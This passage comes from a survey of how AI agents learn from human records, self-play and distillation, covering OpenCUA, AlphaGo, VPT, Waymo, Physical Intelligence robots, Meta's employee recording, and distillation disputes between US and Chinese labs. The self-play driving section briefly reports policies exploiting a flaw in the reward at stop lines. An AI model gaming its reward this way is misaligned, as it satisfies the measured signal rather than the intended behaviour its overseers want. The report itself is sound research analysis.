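The model that could already use a computer got worse when it trained on the poorer labels, although the people in the videos had done the same things. On a separate test, the new method correctly identified 91.7% of actions, including their details, compared with 72.3% for TongUI. If errors were independent, a 20-step trajectory would be labeled entirely correctly 18% of the time with the new method and 0.2% with TongUI.

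The researchers also put the labelled tutorials in the prompts of stronger models instead of training on them. Claude 4 Sonnet's score on OSWorld rose from 43.9% to 45.5% when its prompt included relevant tutorials with the actions and some written reasoning, but screenshots alone made no difference. OpenAI's o3 rose from 21.8% to 24.3% with relevant tutorials, but gained nothing from tutorials chosen at random. Even strong models could therefore use some of what the tutorials contained.

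Tutorials differ from most work records because their makers usually know the answer before they record. Tutorials show how to use an application, but they show little about how people recover from wrong ideas and nothing about a company's private conventions.

### Writing in the missing reasoning

If a record lacks reasoning, a developer can have a language model write some. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes a collection of 22,600 recorded desktop demonstrations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the screen before and after each step and flagged wrong or redundant steps, which were ignored during training. For the remaining steps, it explained the person's action and included reflections on earlier mistakes. In a test with part of the data, a student trained on these explanations scored 15.3% on OSWorld, compared with 11.5% for one trained on shorter explanations without the reflections.

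A student trained this way learns from two teachers, the person who acted and the model that explained the action. The model can contribute most of the text. In *CUA-Suite* (2026), which uses a similar process, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an average of 497 words per step. Only 18 of those described the action, and the rest described the screen, the supposed reasoning and the outcome.

In principle, such a student can exceed the model that wrote the explanations, because that model only has to explain a correct action, not find it. The largest model in *OpenCUA*, with 72 billion parameters, scored 45.0% on OSWorld with up to 100 steps per task. Claude 4 Sonnet, which is newer than the Claude model that wrote the explanations, scored 41.5%. But the OpenCUA model had also trained on 8,000 trajectories from an agent that used o3, so its lead may not come from the human demonstrations.

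Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, went further by inventing the whole process behind finished software. They gave a language model about 300,000 public code repositories and had it simulate how each one was developed. A main agent wrote the requirements and a plan, and other agents read and wrote individual files. The researchers then replaced the simulated file contents with the real code, so each simulated history ended with the actual program.

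They then improved the reasoning by searching for text that made the real code easier to predict. If $x$ is the code and $z$ the reasoning before it, the aim is

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \log p(x \mid z)$$

The model generated two alternatives for each reasoning step, and the researchers kept an alternative only if it raised the probability of the code. They repeated this three times.

To test whether the invented histories helped, they continued the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 billion tokens. Only 12% of the tokens differed between versions, which contained either the raw repositories or the reconstructed histories:

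| Test | Raw code | Histories | Histories with improved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2% | 34.5% | 36.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| APTBench (skills used by agents) | 29.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |

The gains are small, and the mathematics score fell slightly. The 2.4-point gain on HumanEval amounts to four problems. A baseline model without the new repositories scored 16.5% on that test, so the finished code helped far more than the reconstructed process did.

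This may be because the reconstruction adds little that was not already in the code or in the model that wrote it. The simulation starts from the finished repository and writes its files in a sensible order. It can't recover a design that the developers tried and abandoned, or a customer complaint that changed their minds. The experiment therefore tests whether spelling out a plausible process helps, and a recording of the real process might help more.

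### Working backwards from an engineer's fix

A finished patch can also help a teacher model produce better trajectories. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the engineer's patch as privileged information. The patch guides how the training data is built, but the student never sees it.

Rejection sampling uses the tests but not the practitioner's patch. On a set of real Python issues, the two teachers in the study never produced a passing patch for 65% and 70% of the issues, so the student had nothing to copy for those issues. Showing the teacher the practitioner's patch would fix this, but the teacher might then open exactly the right file without stating a reason, and the student would learn to guess.

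The method avoids this by turning each patch into a list of facts and steps that an engineer would need before writing it. For the calendar bug, the list might include the facts that the wrong date appears only in some time zones, that one function converts midnight from universal time, and that the company stores other dates without a time. Each entry names the entries that must come before it and an action that would reveal it, such as running the function on a test date. A second model removes entries that nobody could reach without knowing the patch. The typical issue has 18 entries.

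The teacher, which does not see the patch, then works on the issue. Let $U_t$ be the entries that the trajectory has established by step $t$, and $A_t$ the entries it could reasonably establish next. The progress made at step $t$ is

$$\text{progress}_t = \frac{|U_t \setminus U_{t-1}|}{\max(|A_{t-1}|,\,1)}$$

if every new entry was in $A_{t-1}$, and zero otherwise. A step that establishes one of two available facts scores 0.5. A step that edits the function before anything has pointed to it scores zero.

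The teacher writes several ten-step continuations. The method may rewrite one step of a continuation to steer it towards an available entry, but the new step can mention only files and names that have already appeared. The method then chooses the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps its first half, and repeats the process. The finished trajectory goes into the training set only if its patch passes the tests.

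The researchers trained students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These are the results for the larger one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, where "equal amount" means that the new data contained only as many trajectories as rejection sampling had produced:

| Teacher | Rejection sampling | New method, equal amount | New method, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
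| GLM-5 | 38.4% | 39.2% | 49.0% |

With the first teacher, the average cost of running the student also fell, from $0.92 to $0.78 per issue, because the student took fewer unnecessary steps.

Better trajectories explain only a small part of the improvement. With equal amounts of data, the gains ranged from 0.6 to 2.8 points across both students, both teachers and two benchmarks. An unchanged agent's score can vary that much between runs, although all eight comparisons showed a gain. Most of the improvement came with the additional trajectories, which the method could build because the patch helped on issues where the teacher alone would have failed. Giving the teacher more attempts with the same computing power did not close the gap.

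The patch held information that the solver lacked. In a separate test, a model solved 29% to 35% of issues without the list of entries and 94% to 97% with the whole list. Without the check on unsupported steps, the 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, probably because the student had learned to jump to conclusions. The comparison leaves out the teachers' own benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether either student surpassed its teacher.

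### Turning work into new tasks

A developer can also use a record to build a task and let a model find its own solution. This is easy in software, because a project's history includes the bug report, the unfixed code and the tests. It is harder with a consultant's report or a purchasing recommendation, which has no test suite, and the files its author used may be missing.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 such tasks across 612 occupations for *WorkFactory*. For some tasks, a model took a real professional document and inferred the request that might have led to it. Others started from descriptions of occupations and skills, so only part of the collection comes from practitioners' work.

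For each task, a model started with the final document and worked out what information it would require. Choosing a supplier of shipping cartons, for example, requires demand forecasts, price lists and freight costs. The system then found or wrote files containing that information, but left the calculations and the recommendation to the solver. Another model attempted the task and reported anything that made it impossible, such as a missing freight charge, so that the system could fix the problem.

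These checks found many faults. In a trial with 5,000 tasks per method, 32.8% of the tasks made with a simpler method contained contradictory files. Planning the information in detail reduced this to 25.7%, and the repairs reduced it to 4.8%. A student trained on the repaired tasks also did better on GDPval-AA, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' professional documents. Its rating on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, was 1326, compared with 1245 for training on the simpler method's tasks.

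The tasks could support reinforcement learning if a verifier could score the documents reliably, but the researchers leave that to future work. Instead, a teacher, GLM-5.3, attempted each task, and students trained on its trajectories. Simple filters removed repetitive attempts and those with missing documents, but mostly did not check whether the answers were right. The training was therefore off-policy distillation, and the results look like it:

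| Test | Student before (27B) | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (rating) | 975 | 1612 | 1646 |
| JobBench | 37.8 | 63.1 | 66.4 |
| Workspace-Bench | 49.4 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 10.2 | 26.6 | 31.1 |

The student came close to its teacher on the first three tests but did not beat it on any of the four. The 34-point rating gap on GDPval-AA means the teacher would win about 55% of comparisons, and the student's rating is the researchers' own estimate, so the two may be about equal on that test.

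The choice of teacher made a large difference. Another student, with 35 billion parameters, trained on the same 30,000 tasks and reached a rating of 1483 with GLM-5.3 as its teacher, but 1248 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was itself rated 1427. The realistic tasks gave the students relevant practice, but models still produced the demonstrations.

### Human or model trajectories?

None of these studies shows whether a person's trajectory teaches more than a model's. A fair test would have practitioners and a strong model complete the same tasks, train identical students on equal numbers of successful trajectories from each, and compare the students' performance. It would also need to treat reasoning the same way in both sets, since a model writes its reasoning as it works and a person's usually has to be added later.

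The evidence from *OpenCUA* is indirect. Human demonstrations greatly improved models that had been poor at using computers, and adding demonstrations from Windows and macOS also helped on Linux tasks. But those comparisons varied the amount and type of human data, and the 72-billion-parameter model was trained on both human and model trajectories, with no measurement of their separate effects. *Watch and Learn* compares two ways of labelling the same human actions. Both studies show that models can learn from human demonstrations, but not that human demonstrations are better than model trajectories.

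What practitioners' records add probably depends on the task. On public bugs, a strong model can cheaply produce thousands of successful trajectories with reasoning. When success depends on a firm's unwritten rules, the model may be unable to produce any.

### Recording employees at work

In April 2026, Meta told its staff that it would record their computer use to train AI agents. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the software, called the Model Capability Initiative, captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on US employees' computers. Meta argued that agents need real examples of how people use computers, such as choosing from drop-down menus. In an internal memo, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

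Employees asked how Meta would avoid collecting users' personal information or employees' own health and financial details, especially as the software could record them using Gmail. Bosworth replied that the project had passed a privacy review, and suggested that anyone concerned avoid checking personal email on a work computer. Meta also said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews. Employees could not opt out, but Meta did not introduce the software in Europe, where, Platformer notes, privacy and labour laws prevent such tracking.

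Some employees also feared they were training their replacements. The week news of the recording broke, Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

By early June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Later in June, it paused the whole programme because sensitive data was exposed, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). An engineer had found that staff across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations.

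The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026). Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. The petition had passed 1,800 signatures by then. Meta has not explained how it used the recordings or whether any model trained on them, so the episode provides no evidence of how useful they were.

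A company may not need to record its employees' screens to teach a model general skills such as using a menu, because public tutorials already improve models at these tasks. The stronger reason to record employees is to capture what only they know, which is also the material most likely to be confidential.

Other collections take records out of the workplace. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real work from their jobs, and some startups that closed have sold their archives. A contractor may not own the documents or have the right to share them, and the clients described in them have usually not agreed to share them either. Contractors can remove names and confidential figures before uploading a file, but a model learns much less about budgeting from a budget without its figures. People wrote the messages in a closed startup's archive for their colleagues, and a buyer may have no practical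 way to ask them all for permission.

*SWE-chat* avoids most of these problems. The developers it covers chose to install the recording software and publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues included only repositories whose licences allow redistribution. They also ran tools to remove names, email addresses and access keys before releasing the data. However, the collection covers only volunteers working in public, so it has almost none of the private knowledge that would make a company's own records valuable.

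## Can systems that start from human demonstrations surpass people?

Records of practitioners' work teach a model to work as people do. Researchers in game playing, driving and robotics have long trained systems on similar records of people, then let the systems practise for a reward. Of the four systems compared here, only the Go program clearly became better than the best people. The other three improved on what they had learned by imitation, but that doesn't prove they surpassed the people they copied.

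### Go: human games first, then self-play

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned the game in three stages.

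The first was imitation, in which a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It was right in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

In the second stage, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, it beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a search program that played at a good amateur level. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

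The third stage trained another network to predict the winner from a position. When trained on human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The researchers replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors became almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

AlphaGo combined these networks with a search that looked ahead through likely moves. The imitation network worked better for suggesting moves in this search than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on one. Language models can lose variety in the same way when they train on rewards. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later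 version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used one network that produces both move probabilities, $p$, and a prediction of the result, $v$. In each position, a search of 1,600 simulated continuations uses the network's output to find better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol\pi$. The program plays a move from these, and when the game ends, the network trains on the search's probabilities and the actual result, $z$:

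$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the middle term is the usual distillation loss, and the last keeps the network's weights, $\theta$, small. The student is the network, and its teacher is the same network using search to look ahead, which makes it much stronger. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The search improves whenever the network does, so the student always has better moves to copy. This is in effect expert iteration, with the rules of Go as the verifier. A new network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one before it could generate training games.

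The researchers trained an identical network on human games to measure what those games contribute. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0% after three days and a larger self-taught network predicted 51.3% after 40 days. The human-trained network also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. A student can therefore resemble its teachers less and still play better. It is unclear which network better predicted the winners of professional games, because the human-trained network is ahead in the paper's text and the self-taught one is ahead in its table.

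AlphaGo Master started from human games and still surpassed people, beating top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero, which used the same network design and learning algorithm but no human games, beat Master 89–11. Human games may have limited Master, but so may the hand-designed features it also used. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero also won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, but that margin overstates the benefit of dropping human data because Zero also had a better network design than that version. Two changes to the design were worth about 600 Elo points each.

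AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that beginners learn early. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with a program that, unlike the chess models described earlier, did not learn from human games.

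### Minecraft: video first, then rewards

Random play is enough to start learning Go because every game has a winner. In the video game Minecraft, random play can go on for hours without achieving anything, because collecting one log takes about 60 consecutive presses of the attack button, even when the player is already facing a tree. A program that randomly pressed the button half the time would succeed about once in a billion billion tries.

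Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI overcame this in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* by starting from online videos of people playing. As in the later work on desktop tutorials, a separate model first inferred the players' actions from the images. This model learned from 1,962 hours of play by hired contractors, recorded with their key presses and mouse movements, and reached 90.6% accuracy for key presses. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of video. In a smaller test, 100 hours of recordings were almost as useful as the full set, and the researchers estimated that the necessary recordings would cost about $2,000.

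A model trained to imitate the labelled videos could chop down trees, swim and hunt. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors averaged 5.44. Further training on recordings of the contractors building simple houses taught it to make wooden and stone tools.

The researchers then set a much harder goal, which was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes. The model received a reward for each item on the way, from logs to iron tools to diamonds, over about 1.3 million games. The result depended on what it had learned before:

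| Training before the rewards | Result after training on rewards |
|---|---|
| None | Almost no reward, and never collects logs reliably |
| All the videos | Mines iron ore and makes furnaces, but doesn't smelt iron |
| All the videos, then those of the early game | Makes a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The extra training on early-game videos had made the model use existing skills more often, without teaching it new ones. For example, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables. This apparently let the model reach later rewards often enough to learn from them. Baker and colleagues think the model without this step failed at smelting because it was too unlikely to try it, even with the right materials. Language models get stuck in the same way when every attempt at a task fails.

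The model also had to keep skills it could not use yet. While it was learning to chop wood, it got no reward for knowing how to use a furnace, and training could erase that knowledge. The researchers prevented this by penalising the model for behaving too differently from the version trained on videos. Without the penalty, it never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

The best model did better than people at two steps towards making a diamond pickaxe, but worse at making the pickaxe itself. It made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people with the same goal and time limit. People made the diamond pickaxe in 12% of games, nearly five times as often as the model. The model had practised for the equivalent of more than 20 years of continuous play.

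### Driving: rewards for the rare cases

Recordings of human driving contain plenty of ordinary traffic and few dangerous situations, so a model that imitates them gets little practice where mistakes matter most. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried to fix this at the self-driving company Waymo. They took more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and trained a policy on two objectives at once:

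$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the total reward when the policy $\pi$ drives in a simulator, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. The second measures imitation and is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the action $a$ that the human took in situation $s$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The reward $R$ only penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The policy has to learn everything else, such as keeping to its lane, from the recordings.

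The researchers used another model to estimate how likely each segment was to lead to a collision or near miss. They trained each method on the hardest 10% of segments and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
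| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better form of imitation. Over all segments it had slightly more failures, so the reward helped mainly where human examples were scarce. The car also covered less distance, which may explain some of its safety. In another test, a small reward for progress made the car drive considerably further with little loss of safety.

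The simulator makes these rates hard to interpret. Other cars repeat their recorded movements and can't react, so a car that brakes where the human did not may get hit from behind. In a sample of 40 failures per method, this kind of mismatch caused 15 for the combined method and six for the better form of imitation. Lu and colleagues give no failure rate for the human drivers. Collisions are presumably very rare in the recordings, so a policy that fails in 2.81% of ten-second segments has probably not surpassed the recorded drivers.

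### Driving: practice without human drivers

Newer projects drop the recordings and let simulated road users learn from one another, much as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself. The best-known system, Gigaflow, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). Gigaflow uses one policy for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. *SHRED* (2026) trains the three together but gives each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that self-play is attractive because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so practice gets harder without anyone designing harder situations.

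A policy that trains only with copies of itself may depend on how those copies behave. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that, even after 100 billion training steps, planners coped less well with traffic that followed a different, rule-based model than with copies of themselves. Gigaflow reduces this problem by varying the reward weights during training, so that simulated drivers behave differently from one another.

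*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies that learned on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them in real traffic. The policies crossed intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they did worse than Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, relied too much on other cars to give way, and exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines.

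A strange move in Go is fine if it wins, but driving well includes behaving like a human, because other people have to predict what a car will do. *SPACeR* (2025) therefore brings human data back into self-play by rewarding behaviour that is likely under a model of human driving. *TerraZero* argues that a related method, adding an imitation loss, ties the policy to recorded driving and limits what self-play can discover. The right balance between human data and self-play probably depends on how much of the surrounding traffic is human.

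Most of this practice uses simplified information about the road, but a real car has to extract that information from its cameras. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies that work from images, using a version of DAgger to avoid the computation needed to learn directly from images by trial and error. It reports that the driving skills carried over to real-world images after a light adaptation of the vision system.

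### Robots: demonstrations, corrections and practice

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has its robots practise with real laundry, cardboard and coffee machines. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on demonstrations of one task by people operating the robot remotely.

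After that, the robot attempted the task itself. In some attempts, an operator took over when it made a mistake and showed it how to recover. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), explains that these corrections keep small mistakes from adding up, as in DAgger. But they do little to make the robot faster, and the operator's timing and skill limit their quality.

For further improvement, the researchers trained a second model to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty for failure. If $V(o_t)$ is the predicted total reward from situation $o_t$, the advantage of the next $N$ steps is

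$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r_{t+i} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the model predicts 60 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 45. The advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = 5, so the robot is five steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot had knocked over the cup and the prediction were now 80, the advantage would be −30. The advantage can identify a bad grip as the mistake even if the failure comes much later.

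The researchers labelled each action "positive" or "negative" according to its advantage, and counted every human correction as positive. They then trained the robot's model to imitate all the actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works, the label is always "positive". Unlike rejection sampling, which discards failed attempts, this method also uses them and can separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt.

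The gains differed between tasks:

- **T-shirts and shorts:** The success rate was already near its maximum after the demonstrations. Two rounds of practice, with 300 attempts each and no corrections, raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%.
- **Cardboard boxes:** Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but was double its starting level after the second.
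- **Espresso and varied laundry:** Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.
- **A T-shirt with its collar facing up:** The earlier model often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

In one trial, the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. But Amin and colleagues compare it with earlier versions of the same model, not with its human operators. The announcement mentions superhuman performance only as something robots may eventually achieve. People still had to judge each attempt, reset the scene and step in when necessary.

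Physical Intelligence has since published two successors. *RL Token* (March 2026) updates the policy while the robot practises, and the company reports faster work on precise tasks after a few hours of data. *π0.7* (April 2026) describes one general model trained partly on the earlier specialists' practice attempts. The model matched the specialists' success rates on laundry, espresso and boxes, and was sometimes faster. Distillation here produced a student that at least equals several teachers, though it also learned from much more varied data than any one of them.

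The π0.7 announcement also compares the model with people at folding laundry, using a pair of industrial arms for which the model had no laundry data. Its success rate matched that of experienced operators who were using those arms for the task for the first time. These operators averaged 375 hours of practice controlling robots and had produced the original folding demonstrations on another machine. The model therefore equalled its demonstrators' first attempts with the arms, but people would probably improve with practice.

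### What each system surpassed

| System | Better than its imitation-trained version? | Better than people? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes, including champions |
| Video PreTraining | Yes | On iron pickaxes and finding diamonds, but not on diamond pickaxes |
| Waymo's combined method | Yes on the hardest segments, but not overall against the better form of imitation | No human failure rate for comparison |
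| π\*0.6 | Yes | No direct comparison; its successor equalled operators new to a robot |

Go had the best conditions for surpassing people because its rules provide a perfect simulator, its score measures exactly what players want, and playing another game takes only computing time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run, which lasted three days.

Practice in Minecraft is also easy to repeat, and each item has a clear score, but the rewards were too rare to find without first learning from the videos. Simulated driving is easy to repeat too, but the traffic doesn't react as people would, and the reward covers only part of good driving. A robot folding shirts has a fairly clear goal, but every attempt takes real time and someone has to put the shirt back. Physical Intelligence could manage with hundreds of attempts per round because the demonstrations had already taught the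 robot to succeed some of the time.

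## How far can a developer get by distilling a rival's model?

The companies with the best AI models mostly sell access to them, so a rival can buy the models' answers and train on them. US officials and AI companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. The accused developers' progress is a rough test of how far imitation can go. They have come within months of the leading American models without passing them, but how much of that progress came from copying is disputed.

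Early in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to the researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, MiniMax had over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek only 150,000. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. He estimated that the other two collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had about 20 billion. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can also target particular skills through its choice of prompts. Moonshot's targets included coding, tool use and computer vision.

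### Where the copied answers go

Developers first train a new model to predict a vast amount of general text. They then train it on smaller, selected collections, in stages called mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, and finally use reinforcement learning on its own attempts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says developers use distilled data mainly in the two middle stages. A fine-tuning set has on the order of a million prompts with good answers, and finding the prompts is often the hardest part. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics. After that, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning.

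A developer can also use a rival's model as a judge in reinforcement learning. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against written criteria. Lambert doubts this has had much effect, because there were few samples and the strongest models cost too much to use as judges at scale. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He thinks distillation matters less than it used to, since reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

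Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, agrees that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. This training needs some initial successes. Distilled examples supply them cheaply, but a developer can also get them by filtering its own model's attempts. Millidge thinks it is harder to build varied environments that a model can't cheat and to cope with unreliable verifiers, and a rival's answers don't solve those problems. His main evidence is R1-Zero, which was not fine-tuned on traces, although its base model had already been trained on many of them.

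### Start or core?

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six China-based companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it has greatly reduced the time and money needed to train a frontier model. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring this data.

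The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence that the companies wanted the data than that it helped them. Some of the agencies' claims are also hard to reconcile with the timing of the models. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 because the two models' dates were too close.

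AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports the same disagreement. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A developer may not need much data to distill a model. In one project described in the documents, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

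Both sides could be partly right, because distillation and reinforcement learning can make each other more effective. Suppose a model's scores on some test were:

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without distilled data | 20% | 30% |
| With distilled data | 35% | 60% |

In this invented example, the two methods together add 40 points. Removing the distilled data would lose 30 of those points and removing reinforcement learning would lose 25, so an official could call distillation the main cause while an engineer could say the same of reinforcement learning. The two losses total 55 points, more than the whole gain, so no single percentage describes what distillation contributed.

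### Catching up with less computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company at this disadvantage can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Only inventing better methods could take it past the leaders, but catching up through the other two would make overtaking easier later.

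Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times as far. If it went four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would effectively shrink to 2.5-fold. The savings can be much larger on a narrow skill. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the saving in computation was several-fold on graduate-level science questions but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Small students also come closer to larger ones on some skills than on others. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 10 points below the 32-billion one on that mathematics test, but 44 points below it on the harder AIME competition.

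These are estimates from a few models and benchmarks, and Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. The leaders also distil their own models, so efficiency gains that both sides share don't change the gap between them. Leaders could also keep their strongest models private, so followers would have to learn from weaker ones.

### A gap of about three months

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

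K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. Among earlier open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so the gap has not shrunk steadily. On another index, Epoch AI once measured an average lag of three months, and it puts the lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, which may make followers look closer than they are. Raschka also points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

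Even if the gap clearly shrank, that would not show why. The gap depends on release dates as well as ability. K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. A follower might also have bought more chips, hired better researchers or adopted a published algorithm while collecting a rival's answers. Separating these causes would require training the same model with and without the rival's data, then giving both versions the same reinforcement learning.

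A company that only copied other models would be roughly three months behind, since it has to wait for a new model, collect its outputs and train on them. Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible length for a training run alone. But a company doing its own research with fewer chips could be just as far behind. Computing power can't be the whole explanation either. Amazon has plenty of it, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro.

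### What a student loses when the reasoning is hidden

If reasoning traces carry much of what a student learns, hiding them should weaken distillation. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, measured this with small students and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. They fine-tuned students on the teacher's full traces, on its final answers alone, or on traces that another model had rewritten in dense technical language to make them harder to learn from. The tests were school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH):

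| Test and student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
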